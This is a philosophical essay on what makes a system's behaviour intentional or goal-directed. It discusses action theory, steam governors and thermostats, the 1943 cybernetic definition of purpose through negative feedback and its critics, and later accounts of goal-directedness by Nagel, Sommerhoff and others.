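# What makes a system's behaviour intentional: goal-directedness, self-regulation and attribution by observers

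## Doing something on purpose, pursuing a goal and being regulated

A person acts intentionally when she does something on purpose, rather than undergoing a movement that merely happens. The difference is usually easy to see, but it is harder to see with machines that correct their own errors, because they behave like a person trying to get something right. In the University of Houston's account of feedback, a helmsman compares his boat's heading with the heading he intends and steers to correct the error. A governor, the device that steadies the speed of a steam engine, also corrects errors, by cutting the steam when the engine runs fast and admitting more when it slows. Yet people ordinarily describe only the helmsman as acting intentionally. Philosophers and scientists have argued since at least the 1940s about what, if anything, justifies this distinction.

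Engineers have their own reasons for grouping drivers with governors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication "cybernetics", after the Greek word for steersman. In a passage quoted in documenta's *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, he adds that "governor" comes from the same word through Latin, and that he chose the name partly to honour a paper of 1868. That paper, Maxwell's *On Governors*, defines a governor as a part of a machine that keeps the machine's velocity nearly uniform when the driving power or the resistance varies. A textbook chapter, *Introduction to Control Systems*, gives a person steering a car with their eyes open as an example of a closed-loop system (one whose output feeds back into its own control).

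### Moving, acting and acting on purpose

In ordinary speech, the word "act" can apply even to inanimate things, as when acid acts on metal or fire acts on the log it burns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle further distinguishes what human beings do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, and treats it as an exercise of reason. By contrast, on one reading of the *Daode Jing*, the classic Daoist text, the best way of acting is neither unconscious nor purposeful.

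Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the difference between moving and acting by asking what remains when we subtract the arm's going up from a person's raising an arm. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, the movement may be the same, but the sleeper has not raised the arm. Many early modern philosophers answered that what remains is a desire or an act of will that causes the movement, and more recent versions of that answer replace these with an intention. Other philosophers doubt that an action can be divided into a movement and something else.

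An action can be intentional under one description but not under another. Donald Davidson, who gave the causal theory of action its modern form, imagined someone who flips a switch, thereby turning on the light and alerting a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions. The person intentionally flips the switch and turns on the light, but does not intentionally alert the burglar. So the question of whether someone acted intentionally is incomplete unless it specifies a description of the action.

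An intention is the state of being set on doing something, and it can start, guide and stop the action. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: expressing an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. These are connected, but one can occur without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives examples of people who have an intention but have not yet acted. Someone may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, or intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. A person can also wave an arm intentionally without having planned to. Some philosophers therefore distinguish an intention for the future from an "intention in action", which is present in the action itself.

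Someone can also do exactly what they intend without doing it intentionally. Suppose a person intends to skip breakfast, but then forgets about breakfast and so skips it. Their intention matches what happens, but for the action to be intentional, the intention must also play some part in it. This matters for machines, because when an engine runs at the speed its owner wants, there is only a match.

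Purposeful behaviour seems to be a wider category. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, points out that a person who whistles at work seems to act purposefully without having any purpose in mind. On her account, typical purposeful behaviour follows a trajectory, so some events interrupt it and others are parts of it. Bees building a hive appear to qualify. But O'Brien supposes, for the sake of argument, that a bee would keep trying to fly towards nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier it cannot pass, and she doubts that such a bee is an intentional agent. Her imagined cat is a stronger candidate because it stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog comes near. A child who leaves an apple alone because it belongs to her friend goes further than the cat by treating a fact as a reason. These cases suggest that there are many intermediate cases between a falling stone and a deliberating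 adult, and a governor may be one of them.

### Two meanings of "intentional"

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a technical sense that has little to do with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines "intentionality" as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have this feature. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest thing to a synonym, and using that word avoids a good deal of confusion.

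A belief that it is raining is about the rain, but nobody need have formed it on purpose. Hopes, loves and fears have aboutness too, and their objects need not exist, since one can admire Sherlock Holmes. Intentions are one of many kinds of state with aboutness, and they differ from the others in the part they play in bringing actions about. The two senses of "intentional" are easily confused because the same authors need both. When O'Brien says that intentional agents have "intentional states", she means states that are about things, such as beliefs and desires, not states that the agents enter deliberately.

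Whether a governor does anything on purpose is a separate question from whether anything inside it is about the speed of the engine. Even if something inside it is about the speed, that doesn't show that the governor acts on purpose, because a thing can be about something without doing anything, as a street map is about a town.

### Goals and functions

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour directed towards an end state. Researchers dispute whether it requires a mind, partly because they use the term in different ways. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that researchers who study animal behaviour often reserve it for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires. They would contrast it with an insect's flight towards a light, which is instinctive. But the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wrote about purposiveness in living things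 generally, would have counted the insect's flight as goal-directed. Whether a simple system "has a goal" can therefore depend on which usage the speaker has in mind.

A function is what a part or trait is for, which is different from a goal. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but as Okasha says, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could reach an end state or fall short of one. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach somewhere warmer, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Statements about functions do not always carry over in this way from the part to the whole animal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, for example, but its owner is not trying to pump blood.

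The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. The two often seem to coincide in behaviour, as opposed to organs. Saying that the goal of a bird's dance is to attract mates, for example, is practically the same as saying that this is its function. Wright's example of a difference was freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. The goal of this movement, Wright said, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lamps. He thought its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

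Okasha accepts the main point but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but the benefit of responding to it is probably not oxygen. The leading hypothesis is that moving up and down helps them avoid predators. On the standard theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so avoiding predators would then be the function and constant light the goal.

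Okasha also narrows Wright's conclusion. Wright allowed a behaviour's function to be either a correlate of its goal or a further consequence of it. Okasha finds the second possibility much less clear. Suppose that a behaviour achieves its goal, and that this in turn brings about some benefit. Reaching the goal is then itself advantageous, because it leads to the benefit, so it could equally well be called the function. Which step we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly distinct only where the benefit is a correlate of the goal, as safety from predators is a correlate of dim light.

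A thermostat placed next to a hot lamp shows the same gap. It keeps the air around its sensor at the chosen temperature while the rest of the room goes cold. Its function is still to keep the room warm, but it tracks the temperature of its sensor. Neither fact shows that the thermostat does anything on purpose, and the corresponding facts do not show this of the plankton either.

### How a governor and a thermostat work

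Early steam engines drove machinery that had to run at a steady rate, but an engine's speed depends on its load as well as its steam supply. If an engine is powering several looms and someone connects another, the ones already running will slow down. A worker could open the steam valve when the engine slows and close it when the engine speeds up, but Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, notes that the worker might not react quickly enough. Millers had faced a similar problem, because millstones tend to separate as they turn faster, which spoils the flour. Thomas Mead used a centrifugal pendulum to sense the speed of a mill (Bissell, *History of automatic control*). James Watt adapted the windmill governor to the steam engine in the late 1780s, according to *Historical introduction*.

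In Watt's device, a vertical spindle geared to the engine's flywheel turns at a rate proportional to the engine's speed. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball (a "flyball") at its end. The arms move a sleeve that slides along the spindle, and a linkage connects the sleeve to the throttle valve in the steam pipe. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) explains that when the engine is at rest, gravity keeps the arms vertical and the valve is fully open.

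Suppose a weaver disconnects a loom. The engine has less work and speeds up, and the spindle speeds up with it. The balls swing outwards and rise, the sleeve shifts, and the valve narrows. Less steam reaches the cylinder, so the engine slows again. If someone adds a loom instead, the engine slows, the balls sink, the valve opens wider, and the extra steam restores most of the lost speed. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual state and a reference state drives a change that shrinks the gap.

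Control engineers usually divide such a loop into a sensor that measures the quantity, a controller that processes the measurement, and an actuator that acts on the system being controlled. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Watt's governor combines all of these roles in one device. The weight of the balls, the length of the arms and the setting of the linkage together determine roughly what speed the engine settles at, and no separate part stores the desired speed. The engine's speed still varies a little with the load.

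A household thermostat is easier to analyse in this way. In one common type, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as the temperature changes. Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a controller based on a bimetallic rod in 1783. When the room cools enough, the strip closes an electrical contact and the furnace starts. When the room has warmed up, the strip bends back and breaks the contact, and the furnace stops. A dial shifts the temperature at which this happens, called the set point, which is the reference value from which the regulator's error is measured. Unlike the governor, which adjusts its valve gradually, this thermostat can only switch the furnace on or off, so the room's temperature drifts up and down around the set point.

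Descriptions like these easily slip into the language of purpose. Cornelius Drebbel, a Dutch engineer born in 1572, built an early thermostat in which a tube of alcohol responded to heat and so adjusted a fire. *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor* says that the device senses, acts and has, "in a philosophical sense, a purpose".

### Where the difference might lie

If the worker at the steam valve were quick enough, he could move it just as the governor would, by the same amounts and at the same moments. He would be closing the valve on purpose, but people would not ordinarily say that of the governor. This raises Wittgenstein's subtraction problem again, with a valve in place of an arm. If the behaviour can be the same in both cases, which other features of a system make its behaviour intentional? The worker can see, want and believe things, and he could walk away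 from the valve. It is not obvious which of these matter, or whether a more elaborate machine could have them.

The worker closed the valve because he meant to stop the looms from running too fast. O'Brien takes explanations like this, which cite the states that guide behaviour, to be distinctive of intentional agents. With the governor, tracing the motion from spindle to valve fully explains why the valve closes. But a physiologist could presumably also trace a chain from the worker's eyes to his hand, and it is then unclear what his intention adds to the explanation.

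Whether a process counts as goal-directed may also depend on the observer. Okasha cites psychological evidence that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and he suggests that theorists may have grouped some processes together as goal-directed only because people perceive them in a similar way. If something like that is true of intentions too, we would have to examine the people who describe the governor, as well as its spindle, sleeve and valve, to settle whether its behaviour is intentional.

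## Purpose defined as control by negative feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that covers self-correcting machines as well as people. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Engineers already knew negative feedback from governors and thermostats, but applying it to animals and people was new.

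### Studying a system from outside

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) chose to study how an object's output relates to its input, without examining its internal structure. They called this method "behavioristic". Output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They defined behaviour broadly, as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings.

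The method makes it easier to compare organisms with machines, which are built very differently inside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow pointed out that a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, while a television receiver scans its picture point by point, like a retina with a single cone. Yet an animal and a machine that both follow a light may behave in much the same way. The three men thought the same methods would serve for both unless someone found a qualitative difference between them, and in their view nobody had.

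### Sorting behaviour into kinds

Almost everything "behaves" in this sense, so they divided behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown object's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird uses energy that stays outside its body.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. They held that not all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final position. Reaching a target is intrinsic to the way a homing torpedo works, but not to the way a gun works, since someone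 can equally well fire a gun at random.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors next divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback, meaning that it is controlled by how far the system still is from its goal. They called purposeful behaviour that does so "teleological". They did not count the other kind of feedback engineers use in amplifiers, where some of the output returns as input and adds to the signal. Their definition includes a machine that follows a moving target by continuously steering towards its light, but excludes a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for a nerve impulse from the eye to alter it.

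Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is of the first order, because it only has to foresee the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also suggests that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot make predictions of the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates other mammals from human beings.

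"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not discuss the steam governor. Together with its engine and boiler, the governor seems to belong with the active, purposeful, teleological and non-predictive systems. A helmsman who allows for a coming gust would belong in the predictive class. The scheme separates the two by how well they anticipate, and none of its divisions corresponds to acting on purpose in the ordinary sense.

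The governor also fits the definition of a goal rather awkwardly. A torpedo that hits a ship has reached a correlation with another object, but an engine running at a steady speed has not. One could say that the engine's speed matches its set point, but the set point would then have to count as an object or event, and no separate part of Watt's governor stores it.

### Feedback that goes wrong

Feedback can make behaviour worse. Suppose a machine chasing a moving light turns too far. The light now acts on it more strongly from the other side, so the machine swings back and overshoots again. If each correction comes late enough, it pushes the machine in the direction it is already swinging, adding to the error instead of opposing it. The swings grow, and the machine misses the light.

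Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, recounts how Wiener took this problem to Rosenblueth and asked whether any patients overshoot when they try to pick up a pencil and then go into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there were such patients. Their condition was called purpose tremor, and it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes a patient who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

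The resemblance is good evidence that reaching for things depends on feedback, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback. This is because the patient still intends to drink, and is trying to, while the feedback loop that should bring the glass to his lips is failing.

### Purpose without causes

Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future goal to cause present behaviour. Negative feedback avoids this problem, since each error signal comes before the correction it produces. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and called purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final".

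Nahas finds this remark very odd and considers three readings. It may contrast ordinary causal chains with the circular kind in a feedback loop, but it covers all purposeful behaviour, including the kind without feedback. It may mean that talk of purpose is a useful description and does not explain anything causally. Nahas thinks it most likely assigns causes to the study of a thing's insides and purposes to the study of its behaviour. If either of the last two readings is right, saying that the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship does not explain what made it turn.

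### An interpretation or a physiological fact?

The authors conceded that the words "may be interpreted" made their definition of purposeful behaviour vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of how they understood voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink, they said, selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They called the purpose of such an act "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

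It is hard to treat purpose as a physiological fact while using the behaviouristic method, which deliberately leaves out facts about the inside of the body. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" makes the difficulty worse by observing that stimulating the motor regions of the brain sets off the pathways that lead to movement, but does not set off a purpose. If the stimulated arm rises exactly as it would if the person had raised it, Wittgenstein's subtraction problem arises, because the output is the same in both cases but, by the paper's account, only one of them has a purpose behind it.

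A defender of the method could reply that a single movement is not enough evidence. If someone puts an obstacle in the way, a thirsty person will reach round it, whereas a stimulated arm will presumably carry on as before, so enough trials would reveal the difference in behaviour. I think this is the best reply available, but it changes the definition, because purpose now depends on what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise. It also still puts the thirsty person and the homing torpedo in the same category.

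### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

Another problem is that *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* says all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet in the same passage divides purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without it.

Nahas suggests that *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* uses "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, a signal from the goal must start any purposeful behaviour, but such signals continue to modify only teleological behaviour. This fits the example of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. However, it stretches the term, because the paper defines negative feedback as control by the error at a given time, and seeing the frog beforehand does not correct any error in the strike.

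The repair does not work for their other example, a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object. The machine is insensitive to light, so no signal from the object reaches it. They had said that a gun's performance is not purposeful, yet whoever sets this machine aims it just as a marksman aims a gun. So either the gun is purposeful too, or the machine is not. The most consistent course would have been to drop the machine and allow that a snake's purpose might lie in how it prepares its strike. But then an observer would need to look at more than the strike, and perhaps at more than behaviour.

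### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition seven years later. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* published his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Part of the dispute was about wording. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He was right, but his point does little to weaken the 1943 paper's argument. The 1943 paper had already conceded that the term was too broad to be useful until it was subdivided, and separating active from passive cases would exclude a motionless object.

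Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more serious. The word appears once, unexplained, in the paper's definition of a goal. Taylor took it to mean any mutual relationship between two things, and in that sense practically every process that ends does so in a correlation with something. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the idea of an "inner goal" in cybernetics, gives the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite position at a definite time, but this was clearly not the clock's goal. She explains that the final position is irrelevant to understanding how the clock had been running. That seems correct, but it means that a final condition is not enough to make something a goal. The condition also has to play some part in the behaviour that leads up to it.

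Rosenblueth and Wiener dismissed some of Taylor's objections as merely verbal, but their reply further weakened their position on the scope of purpose. They now allowed that passive objects could behave purposefully. According to Nahas, their examples were a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. They had earlier used an ordinary roulette wheel as their model of purposelessness, but now held that adding a weight to one side was enough to give it a purpose. If so, it is hard to see why a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl should not have one too.

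In his best-known counterexample, aimed at feedback, Taylor imagined a ship pulling a torpedo by a rope fixed to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship and hits it, and if something knocks it off course, the rope pulls it back. Taylor had restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose what it is doing. The roped torpedo seems to fit that description as well as a homing torpedo does, yet few people would say it was seeking the ship.

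The ship supplies the roped torpedo's energy, but Rosenblueth and Wiener could not use this to dismiss the torpedo as merely passive once they had admitted passive purposes. Taylor could also have given his torpedo a motor and used the rope only for steering. A better answer starts from a remark in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, reported by Rózsahegyi, that a light-sensitive machine may have the goal of seeking light or of avoiding it. The same signal can lead to opposite behaviour, depending on how the machine is built, whereas a taut rope can only pull. This is a real difference between the two torpedoes, but it concerns how the signal is used inside the machine, which the behaviouristic method had set aside.

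### Whose purpose is it?

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the designer's purposes were irrelevant. In a passage quoted at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, they imagined a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls rather than a human driver were steering it.

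It may make very little difference to predicting where the car will go next. But the example takes the purpose as given. A driver who only wants to frighten the man, and plans to brake at the last moment, could follow exactly the same path up to that moment as a driver who wants to kill him. The two have different purposes all along, but their behaviour so far does not show which is which. If the car breaks down before it reaches the man, waiting will not show it either, although one of the drivers was still trying to kill him.

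In his rejoinder Taylor accepted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the complaint that he had not given his own account of purpose, and offered one. Roughly, behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that thing about. He added that observers may have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but that agents need not watch their own behaviour to know their own purposes. This is a strong point against Rosenblueth and Wiener, because the 1943 paper had based the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity.

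Taylor's own account puts the dispute in better terms but does not settle it. He wanted it to cover habitual and unreflective action, so he allowed beliefs to be tacit. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But if sitting down is enough to show a belief about a chair, an opponent can say that turning towards the sound of a propeller shows a belief about a ship. To resist this, Taylor would need to explain what makes an inner state a belief.

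He also said that the thesis was not new. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed an almost identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

### The target and the final state

The philosopher Israel Scheffler later found a further ambiguity, which Rózsahegyi discusses. The 1943 definition makes a goal a final condition, but Rosenblueth and his co-authors also wrote of signals coming from the goal while the behaviour is under way. A condition that does not exist yet cannot send signals, so Scheffler concluded that the goal must be the object the behaviour is directed at, such as the ship. Some of their examples fit this reading, since they named the source of the sound as the goal of an acoustic torpedo. However, this reading requires the object to exist, which is a problem because people often look for things that are not there.

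Rózsahegyi thinks that the target object cannot be the whole of the goal either. A machine that seeks light and one that avoids it both respond to the same lamp, but they end up in different relations to it. The relation depends on the machine's internal structure as well as on the signals. Explaining why the machine has that structure, she argues, requires mentioning the people who built it and what they wanted. She still distinguishes a torpedo from a hunting rifle. The appearance of a target changes how the whole torpedo works, whereas the rifle fires in the same way whether or not there is an animal in front of it. So the torpedo has something of its own that the rifle lacks, even if its goal makes sense only as part of some human project.

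### Can an observer find feedback from outside?

In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970), the philosopher William Wimsatt observed that the critics had mostly objected to the behaviouristic assumptions and to the word "teleological", and that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. He asked whether feedback can be identified from outside at all, given that it depends on how one divides a system into parts.

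Suppose a device is meant to keep its output *y* close to a reference value *r*. It subtracts *y* from *r* and multiplies the error by nine to produce its output, so *y* = 9(*r* − *y*), which simplifies to *y* = 0.9*r*. A second device has no feedback loop and multiplies *r* by 0.9. If we ignore delays, an observer who sees only *r* and *y* cannot tell which device uses feedback.

The natural way to tell the two devices apart is to disturb their output. If a disturbance *d* is added, the device with the loop cancels nine tenths of it and gives *y* = 0.9*r* + 0.1*d*, while the plain multiplier cancels none of it and gives *y* = 0.9*r* + *d*. However, an engineer could build a third device that measures the disturbance directly and subtracts nine tenths of it in advance. Its output is also 0.9*r* + 0.1*d*, although it never compares that output with the reference. In practice, such a device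 would fail to cancel any kind of disturbance it could not measure. A long and varied series of tests can therefore give good evidence of feedback, though the feedback itself is still something inside the device.

The steam engine shows that whether one finds a feedback loop depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. The governor's spindle, balls and valve linkage, taken alone, convert a speed into a valve setting and contain no loop. An observer who treats the engine and governor together as a closed box sees only that the speed changes rather little when the load does. The loop appears only when one divides the box into an engine and a governor and notices that each acts on the other.

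An engineer can still test for feedback by disconnecting the linkage and seeing whether the engine now slows down more when someone adds a loom. The result does not depend on how anyone describes the machine, but the engineer has to open the machine to run the test. In a 1945 paper that Nahas quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. If such structures can differ in whether they have feedback, then Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition of teleological behaviour relies on the kind of fact that their method excluded.

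## Goal-directedness as reaching the same end in different ways

Anyone can see whether something keeps reaching the same end by different routes, even when a feedback loop is hard to detect without opening the machine. William James, quoted in *Without Miracles*, illustrated this with a frog and air bubbles. From the bottom of a jar of water, both take the shortest way up. Under an upturned jar full of water, the bubbles stay pressed against the roof, while the frog explores until it finds a way down and round the brim to the surface.

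Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers based their definitions of goal-directedness on this contrast. Like Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, they wanted a definition that mentioned neither minds nor causes in the future. But they identified goals by how a system behaves across many different circumstances.

### Plasticity and persistence

Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same end from different starting points or by different paths. Persistence is the capacity to reach that end by compensating for a disturbance, meaning a change that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates both with a falcon. A falcon released anywhere in a grassy field will make its way to any prey nearby, which shows plasticity. If the prey moves or something gets in the way, the falcon changes its flight, which shows persistence.

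Experimenters can easily miss this kind of variation. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* criticises behaviourists for often relying on automatic counters, which recorded that an animal had pressed a lever but not how it reached the lever or which paw it used.

The biologist E. S. Russell, an early source for these ideas, held in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* that directiveness is a fundamental feature of living things and that no inorganic system shares it, which would rule out a governor. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel dropped the restriction to living things. Braithwaite called behaviour plastic if it can reach its goal under more than one set of surrounding conditions, and he called the whole range of such conditions its "variancy". Plasticity comes in degrees because this range can be wider or narrower.

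Nagel's main example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a simplified version, in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks or sweats out a lot of water, both organs change their rates until the blood is back near 90%.

Let *w* be the percentage of water in the blood, and suppose that each organ shifts its rate in proportion to the error, *w* − 90. If the kidneys contribute a correction of −*a*(*w* − 90) and the muscles one of −*b*(*w* − 90), the percentage changes at the rate −(*a* + *b*)(*w* − 90). The error shrinks whether the blood starts with too much water or too little. If the kidneys weaken, so that *a* falls, the muscles still bring the percentage back to 90, but more slowly.

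Nagel stated the general idea in terms of a system's parts. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and one part then changes in a way that would take the system out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called this change a "primary variation", as Tugby explains in *Teleology*. The system is "directively organised" if its parts then change so as to keep it in the goal state or return it there. The more primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organised it is.

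### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a definition of goal-directedness that rules out lucky coincidences. Suppose a stoker happens to throw on more coal just as someone connects another loom. The engine keeps its speed, but the stoker would have added the coal anyway. A governor opens the valve because of the added load, and would have opened it less for a smaller one.

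Sommerhoff called the relation in the second case "directive correlation". Roughly, a response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome if they meet two conditions. First, an earlier event affects both, so that if it had been different (within limits), both would have been different. Second, each resulting pair would still have led to the outcome, whereas mismatched pairs would not. For example, if someone drinks half a litre of water, half a litre enters her blood and her kidneys remove an extra half-litre. If she had drunk a litre, both amounts would have doubled. Either pair leaves the blood at 90% water, but half a litre in and a litre out would not.

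Conant and Ashby treat Sommerhoff's account of regulation as perhaps the most general, and restate it with five variables. One is the set of all possible events, such as everything that might happen at an airport, and another is the subset of good events that effective regulation ensures. The other three are the disturbances, the regulator's responses and the behaviour of the rest of the system.

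### Nagel's three views

In his 1977 lectures, Nagel compared three accounts of what makes a process goal-directed, which he called the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view. On the intentional view, the standard case is a person who has a goal in mind and acts to achieve it. This view does not require causes in the future, because the intention comes before the action.

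Andrew Woodfield defended a version of the intentional view in 1976. According to Okasha, Woodfield thought that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that we extend this concept to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is clearly goal-directed, though nothing in its genetic material is usefully like a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole but thinks Woodfield may still be right that describing organisms in terms of goals involves some anthropomorphism. A follower of Woodfield could also deny that the tadpole's development has a goal. The governor would be a doubtful case on this view, since it is hard to say which part of it is at all like a want.

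Ernst Mayr proposed the program view, in which a goal-directed process has an endpoint and an evolved program, such as instructions in DNA, guides it there. Learning can modify "open" programs but not "closed" ones. He held that negative feedback makes such processes more precise but does not make them goal-directed. Nagel replied that having a program is not enough. The knee-jerk reflex is programmed, but Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that it lacks the persistence Nagel required.

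Nagel also argued that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program, so "goal-directed" cannot mean "guided by a program". Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we tell that something is goal-directed is a different question from what makes it so. He is right, though he also has doubts about the idea of a genetic program.

Nagel preferred the system-property view, on which a system, whether a person, a plant or a machine, is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. He took plasticity and persistence as the main evidence of that organisation, but some very simple things have both.

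### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone knocks it away. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum that swings to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases "the equilibrium problem".

If the bowl contains thick syrup, the marble's distance from the bottom shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to that distance. The percentage of water in the blood returns to its resting value according to the same equation, with different constants. An observer who watched only that one quantity in each system couldn't tell which system had a goal.

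One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel noted a precedent, since physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, but he thought that the term "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly all processes and so be superfluous. Bedau adds that faulty systems would then have the wrong goals. If diseased kidneys kept the blood at 85%, we would have to say that 85% was their goal.

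Tugby suggests that the marble might be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. If someone takes the marble out of the bowl, it will not return to it. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers Nagel, because a concept can apply to everything and still be useful, as temperature is. But it matters how one measures the degree. A stone will fall to earth from an enormous range of starting points, so the range alone would give it a high score. However, the stone cannot get round a shelf, which suggests that the variety of obstacles a system can overcome matters more than the number of places it can start from.

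Another response, which Bedau rejects, is that having a goal depends on people taking an interest in the system. Nagel instead looked for a further condition that marbles and pendulums would not meet.

### Nagel's independence condition

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, the value of one variable is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau works through the possibilities.

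Requiring at least two independent variables to govern a goal-directed system would exclude an ideal pendulum, but not all pendulums. Bedau imagines one hanging from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and another hanging from a balloon, so that the pull of gravity on it varies slightly with its altitude. Each has two independent variables, but neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Most real pendulums would also meet the requirement, since things like air resistance affect them.

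In both of these examples, only gravity pulls the weight back. If Nagel's condition required two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles, it would exclude both. But it would still include a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath, which has no goal even though gravity and magnetism both pull the weight back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water and not to each other.

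Another reading requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. Bedau objects, as Woodfield had, that this requirement excludes the systems it should include, because matching corrections to disturbances is what makes a system persistent.

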